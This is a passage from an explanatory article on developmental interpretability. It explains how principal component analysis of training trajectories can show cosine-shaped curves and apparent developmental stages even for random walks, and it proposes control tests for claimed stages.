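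A bigger problem is that the formula predicts a switch for any finite number of tasks, given enough data, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of one. They may have been too small to memorise so many tasks accurately, and smaller networks did stop switching at slightly lower numbers of tasks. They may have needed more training, or lost the ability to change by the time the formula favoured a switch. Or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule, which describes how probabilities change with more data, not how a single network moves through weight space. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

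In its simple form, the account also covers only switches to more complex solutions, so it does not explain the stages in which Hoogland and colleagues' models became simpler. The formula would favour a simpler solution with the same loss, but it does not explain why a network would find the more complex one first.

### How researchers find stages in 2026

By 2026, developmental interpretability was a recognised branch of research into how networks work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists it among six research orientations in its survey of the field. The survey has separate sections on detecting sudden changes in training, finding internal signs that precede them, and tracing them to particular components. The LLC has an entry in the mathematical appendix, but no heading mentions essential dynamics.

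The LLC's main advantage is that researchers don't need to know in advance what a network will learn. A progress measure, by contrast, tracks one known skill. For example, a progress measure for induction heads might be how strongly a head attends to the token it should copy. This shows clearly when that skill develops but misses everything else. Researchers can use the LLC to find a period when something changed, then use more specific measurements to identify what it was.

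A single LLC for a whole network can reveal only changes large enough to affect the network's total complexity. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the LLC for separate parts of a network, or on particular kinds of text, which can show which heads are changing and what they are specialising in. The token susceptibilities in *Embryology of a Language Model* extend this analysis to single tokens.

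The compute needed to estimate the LLC is still an obstacle. For the small language model, estimating it at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on a powerful graphics processor, although Hoogland and colleagues later reduced this to about two hours per run on Google's specialised chips by taking fewer samples. Essential dynamics needs only the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so it takes much less compute on a large model. It is a reasonable first look at a training run if researchers then check each bend against a measurement that does not come from the map, as Carroll and colleagues did.

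## Would a random walk draw the same curves?

A random walk, in which each step's direction is random, would draw largely the same curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into smooth cosine curves and puts most of the variance into a few components. A bend in a training trajectory is therefore weak evidence of a developmental stage until someone has ruled out a random walk as the explanation.

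Protein researchers met the problem earlier, and Berk Hess worked out the effect for simulated proteins in 2000. In *ED analysis*, a message to users of a simulation program, Hess (2004) attributed a puzzling half-circle in one user's plot to random diffusion. Schultze (2021) describes the cosines as a powerful test of whether a protein simulation has run long enough.

### Three images learned in turn

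The effect does not even need randomness. Suppose a network learns three images one at a time, and we record the probability it gives to the correct label of each. PCA places the four checkpoints as follows:

| Images learned | Probabilities | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| One | (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
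| Two | (1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Explained variance | | 68% | 20% | 12% |

Each image's classification changes from wrong to right once and stays right. The second component still falls and then rises, so a plot of the first two components is U-shaped. A viewer could mistake the bottom of the U for a turning point in training, although the network learns at a constant rate throughout.

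The U appears because each step is at right angles to the others, so the start and end are only √3 (about 1.73) apart, although the path between them is 3 long. The first component puts the checkpoints in order, and the others bend the line to match all the distances between checkpoints.

Random steps are also almost at right angles to each other when there are many more dimensions than steps. A random walk with three steps of length 1 would therefore give nearly the same table.

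### From four points to a long walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's proof builds on a 2017 paper by Moore and Ahmed about the evolution of influenza, and corrects several errors in it. Each position in a random walk is the sum of the steps so far, so taking differences between neighbouring positions recovers the steps. For a walk recorded at n points, PCA needs the eigenvectors of a matrix that is, in effect, the inverse of taking differences twice.

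A cosine keeps its shape when one takes differences twice, and only its size and sign change. The eigenvectors are therefore cosines. At point t, the k-th one is

uₖ(t) = cos(πkt/n)

so the first component makes half an oscillation during the walk, the second makes a full one, and the third makes one and a half. Their eigenvalues are

λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

where the approximation holds if k is much smaller than n. For the four checkpoints above, the exact formula gives 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29, which are 68%, 20% and 12% of their total.

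In a long walk, the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. This series adds up to π²/6, so the total is n²/6 and component k explains

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7%, and the first 12 explain about 95%. (An intermediate formula in the paper divides by the spread around the starting point instead of the mean, which would make the shares add up to only a third. The paper then rescales them, so the final result is right.)

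Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result by simulating 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The simulated curves usually differed from the predicted ones by less than the thickness of the plotted lines. The result holds for steps from almost any distribution, as long as they average zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't change the result if the walk is long enough.

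### A vertex in pure noise

The eigenvalues fall as 1/k², so the size of each oscillation falls as 1/k. If θ runs from 0 to π during the walk, the first three coordinates are, apart from an overall scale,

x = cos θ, y = ½ cos 2θ, z = ⅓ cos 3θ

Plotting any two of the coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path traced by two oscillations at right angles. Since cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1, the first two coordinates follow the parabola y = x² − ½.

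The walk reaches the tip of the parabola exactly halfway through, at θ = π/2. The tip is a vertex, just like the peak in the earlier example of an osculating circle. The other two plots look like this at the same moment:

| Components | Curve near the halfway point | Feature | Centre of osculating circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | y = x² − ½ | Vertex | (0, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | y ≈ z² − ½ | Vertex | (0, 0) |
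| 1 and 3 | z = (4/3)x³ − x | Inflection | None |

The curve is straight at an inflection, so no circle fits it there. A form requires a vertex or a cusp in all three plots, so the halfway point of a random walk is not a form.

It comes close, however. The two circles that exist have the same centre, and with q at the origin, the point meets the condition (γ − q)γ′ = 0 in all three components. Hoogland and colleagues checked only this condition. The point fails the other because the first and third components are still changing. Anyone who looks at a single plot, or checks only the easier condition, could therefore report a milestone in pure noise.

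### Comparison with trained transformers

The shares for a random walk are strikingly close to those of the small language model:

| Path | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, evenly spaced checkpoints | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Random walk, logarithmically spaced checkpoints | 66% | 14% | 6% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

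The match should make readers cautious about the language model's curves, but it does not show that the model's training was random. A network that learned a thousand equally important things one after another would also give 61%, 15% and 7%, because each step would be at right angles to the others, as in a random walk.

The match is also loose. The formula assumes evenly spaced checkpoints and steps of the same typical size, while real networks change fastest at the start. In the second row, checkpoints are spaced logarithmically between steps 1 and 50,000, so many of them fall early in the run, and the second component turns about 22% of the way through the walk instead of halfway. Changing when checkpoints are saved can therefore move an apparent milestone by thousands of steps.

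A steady drift can change the shares of variance much more. Suppose each step combines a random movement of length 1 with a push of length 0.1 in a fixed direction. After 1,000 steps, the push accounts for about 83% of the variance, because it accumulates while the random movements partly cancel out. The bend remains because PCA requires the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, and a full oscillation is uncorrelated with a steady drift.

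Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the coordinates after PCA, so the smoothing does not affect the shares of variance. But it removes small irregularities that might have distinguished the path from a cosine.

### Random-walk patterns in real weights

Training also differs from a free random walk because the loss pulls the weights towards a minimum. To model this, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein let the walker move a fraction α of the way back to the minimum before each random step. A walker that starts at the minimum first moves away much as a free one would. The pull then balances the random steps at a distance of

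1/√(α(2 − α))

which is about 7 step lengths if α is 0.01. The walker gets there after roughly 50 steps and then wanders around a sphere. In a space with many dimensions, it practically never returns to the centre.

In a real loss landscape, the pull is stronger in some directions than in others. The walk stays free for longer and moves farther in directions where the pull is weak, so these directions dominate PCA. A PCA plot of weights may therefore mostly show movement that has little effect on the loss.

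Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these random walks with the training paths of two real models. The first, a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, initially followed a more directed path than a random walk. But by the middle of training, the variance had evened out across the later components, as it would for a random walk held near a minimum.

The second was a 50-layer ResNet with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Randomly projecting the weights into 30,000 dimensions made PCA feasible. The analysis covered 1,500 consecutive steps each from the beginning, middle and end of training. The variances of the principal components mostly matched those of a random walk, except that the first was too large, especially at the end of training. In the middle of training, the curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that their ends turned slightly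 outward. A drift would produce both differences.

Over whole runs, both models' trajectories looked more like a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially. These comparisons rely on plots, with no measure of how well the curves fit. Still, the ResNet reached 71% validation accuracy, so a network can learn a great deal while its weights follow nearly the same curves as a random walk.

### Phantom oscillations

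PCA can produce waves from data that contain none, and random walks are one case of such data. Shinn named these waves "phantom oscillations" in 2023. They can arise whenever neighbouring measurements are similar, or when the same signal appears with small shifts in time.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that slow waves efficiently describe any smooth signal, so very different data can have the same components. They illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have identical principal components.

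*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Suppose every nerve cell produces the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. The response of cell i is then

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component that follows its slope.

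The same could happen in training. If a network learns every image along the same S-shaped curve, but some images slightly earlier than others, the first component follows the S. The second component follows the slope of the S, which rises and then falls. This second curve might look like a strategy that the network learns and then loses, even though the probability for every image only goes up.

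In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves come first because they explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this order to check a network trained on nuclear physics. Even and odd numbers separate in the first two components of the network's internal representation of proton numbers. A pattern that alternates with every number is the fastest possible wave, so in smooth data it should come last. Its appearance in the leading components suggests that the network has learned something about nuclei.

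### What centring changes

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) applied PCA without the usual centring step, measuring movement from the starting weights instead. Xu trained a transformer with 51 million weights on short stories for 10,000 steps, using the AdamW optimiser and saving the weights every 200 steps. In both runs, one direction accounted for 78 to 81% of the squared movement in each of the model's eight blocks. Xu calls this direction the "backbone" and describes the trajectory as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

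A random walk gives almost the same figure. Its first component holds 8/π², or 81%, of the squared movement without centring and 61% of the variance after centring. For the three images learned in turn, the corresponding shares are 84% and 68%. The uncentred share is larger because it includes the average displacement from the start, and a single direction captures most of that displacement.

Xu also rescaled every displacement to the same length so that the later, larger ones did not dominate. The first two components then explained about 71% and 12% of the variance. For a random walk, the same calculation gives 69% and 13%.

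Xu defends the choice by arguing that centring removes the steady drift and distributes it across all components. But centring subtracts the same average from every checkpoint, which can't do this. For example, positions of 1, 2 and 3 along a line become −1, 0 and 1, which still lie on one line.

Xu also supports the backbone by reporting that early 200-step updates to the weights had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with the backbone, far above the value for unrelated directions. But the backbone comes from those same updates, so even in a random walk of 50 equal steps, the early steps would have a cosine of about 0.2 with the uncentred first component.

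Other results do distinguish this training from a random walk. The updates reversed direction along the backbone at about step 5,100, some time after Xu had doubled the weight of a second training task. When Xu replaced AdamW with SGD, the paths became nearly straight. The training therefore had a direction, but a first component that explains about 80% of the variance is not evidence for it.

### Controls in the regression runs

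Carroll and colleagues trust the bend towards ridge regression only because the loss on new tasks supports it, and the timing strengthens that support. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 3,300 with 46 training tasks and at step 9,200 with 64, and the turn in the second component moved with this minimum. PCA's general tendency to produce arches would not explain why the two move together.

They interpret the first component as a kind of clock for the network's development, so a turn in the second component may just mark the middle of a gradual process. The shapes on their maps resemble distorted Lissajous curves, but they argue that the differences between networks are still informative. For example, the network with 128 tasks turns away sharply in the plot of the second and fourth components.

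The chance baseline is also different when many runs are mapped together. If 24 independent random walks start at the same point, each moves in its own directions, and the first two joint components explain only about 7% of the variance. Carroll and colleagues found 27.5%, which is low compared with the figures for single runs but about four times this baseline. The networks therefore share some directions of change, which is unsurprising because they have the same task and starting weights.

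The map's sensitivity to checkpoint spacing is less reassuring. PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so parts of training with more checkpoints count for more. Fewer than 1% of the regularly spaced checkpoints fall in the first 1,000 steps, compared with about 40% of the logarithmically spaced ones. Carroll and colleagues also smoothed the regular set over fewer checkpoints, so comparing the two sets does not fully isolate the effect of spacing.

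### Tests for a claimed stage

Someone who reports a stage on the basis of trajectory PCA should be able to show four things:

- **Random walks rarely produce the same feature.** The simulated walks should have the same number of checkpoints, the same distances between neighbouring checkpoints and the same smoothing as the real run. One can also shuffle the order of the real changes between checkpoints. In a genuine detour, later changes undo earlier ones, so shuffling should disrupt it, while the arch of a random walk survives.
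- **Other random starts lead to the same change in behaviour.** Similar timing is not enough, because all random walks of the same kind turn at about the same point. What should recur is the change in the network's predictions, since unrelated walks turn in unrelated directions.
- **The feature stays at the same training step when the spacing changes.** Researchers can repeat PCA with regular checkpoints, logarithmic ones, and ones spaced by how far the network has moved. They should also report whether they centred the data.
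- **A measurement made without PCA changes at the same time.** This could be the loss on new tasks, the LLC, or the strength of a particular attention head. Researchers should choose it before looking at the plot.

Cosine-shaped curves neither prove nor rule out a random walk. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, therefore used that theory to analyse correlations in the simulated motion of a copper-carrying protein. The simulations were designed to have strongly cosine-shaped components. A similar analysis could compare the changes between a network's checkpoints with those expected from independent random steps.
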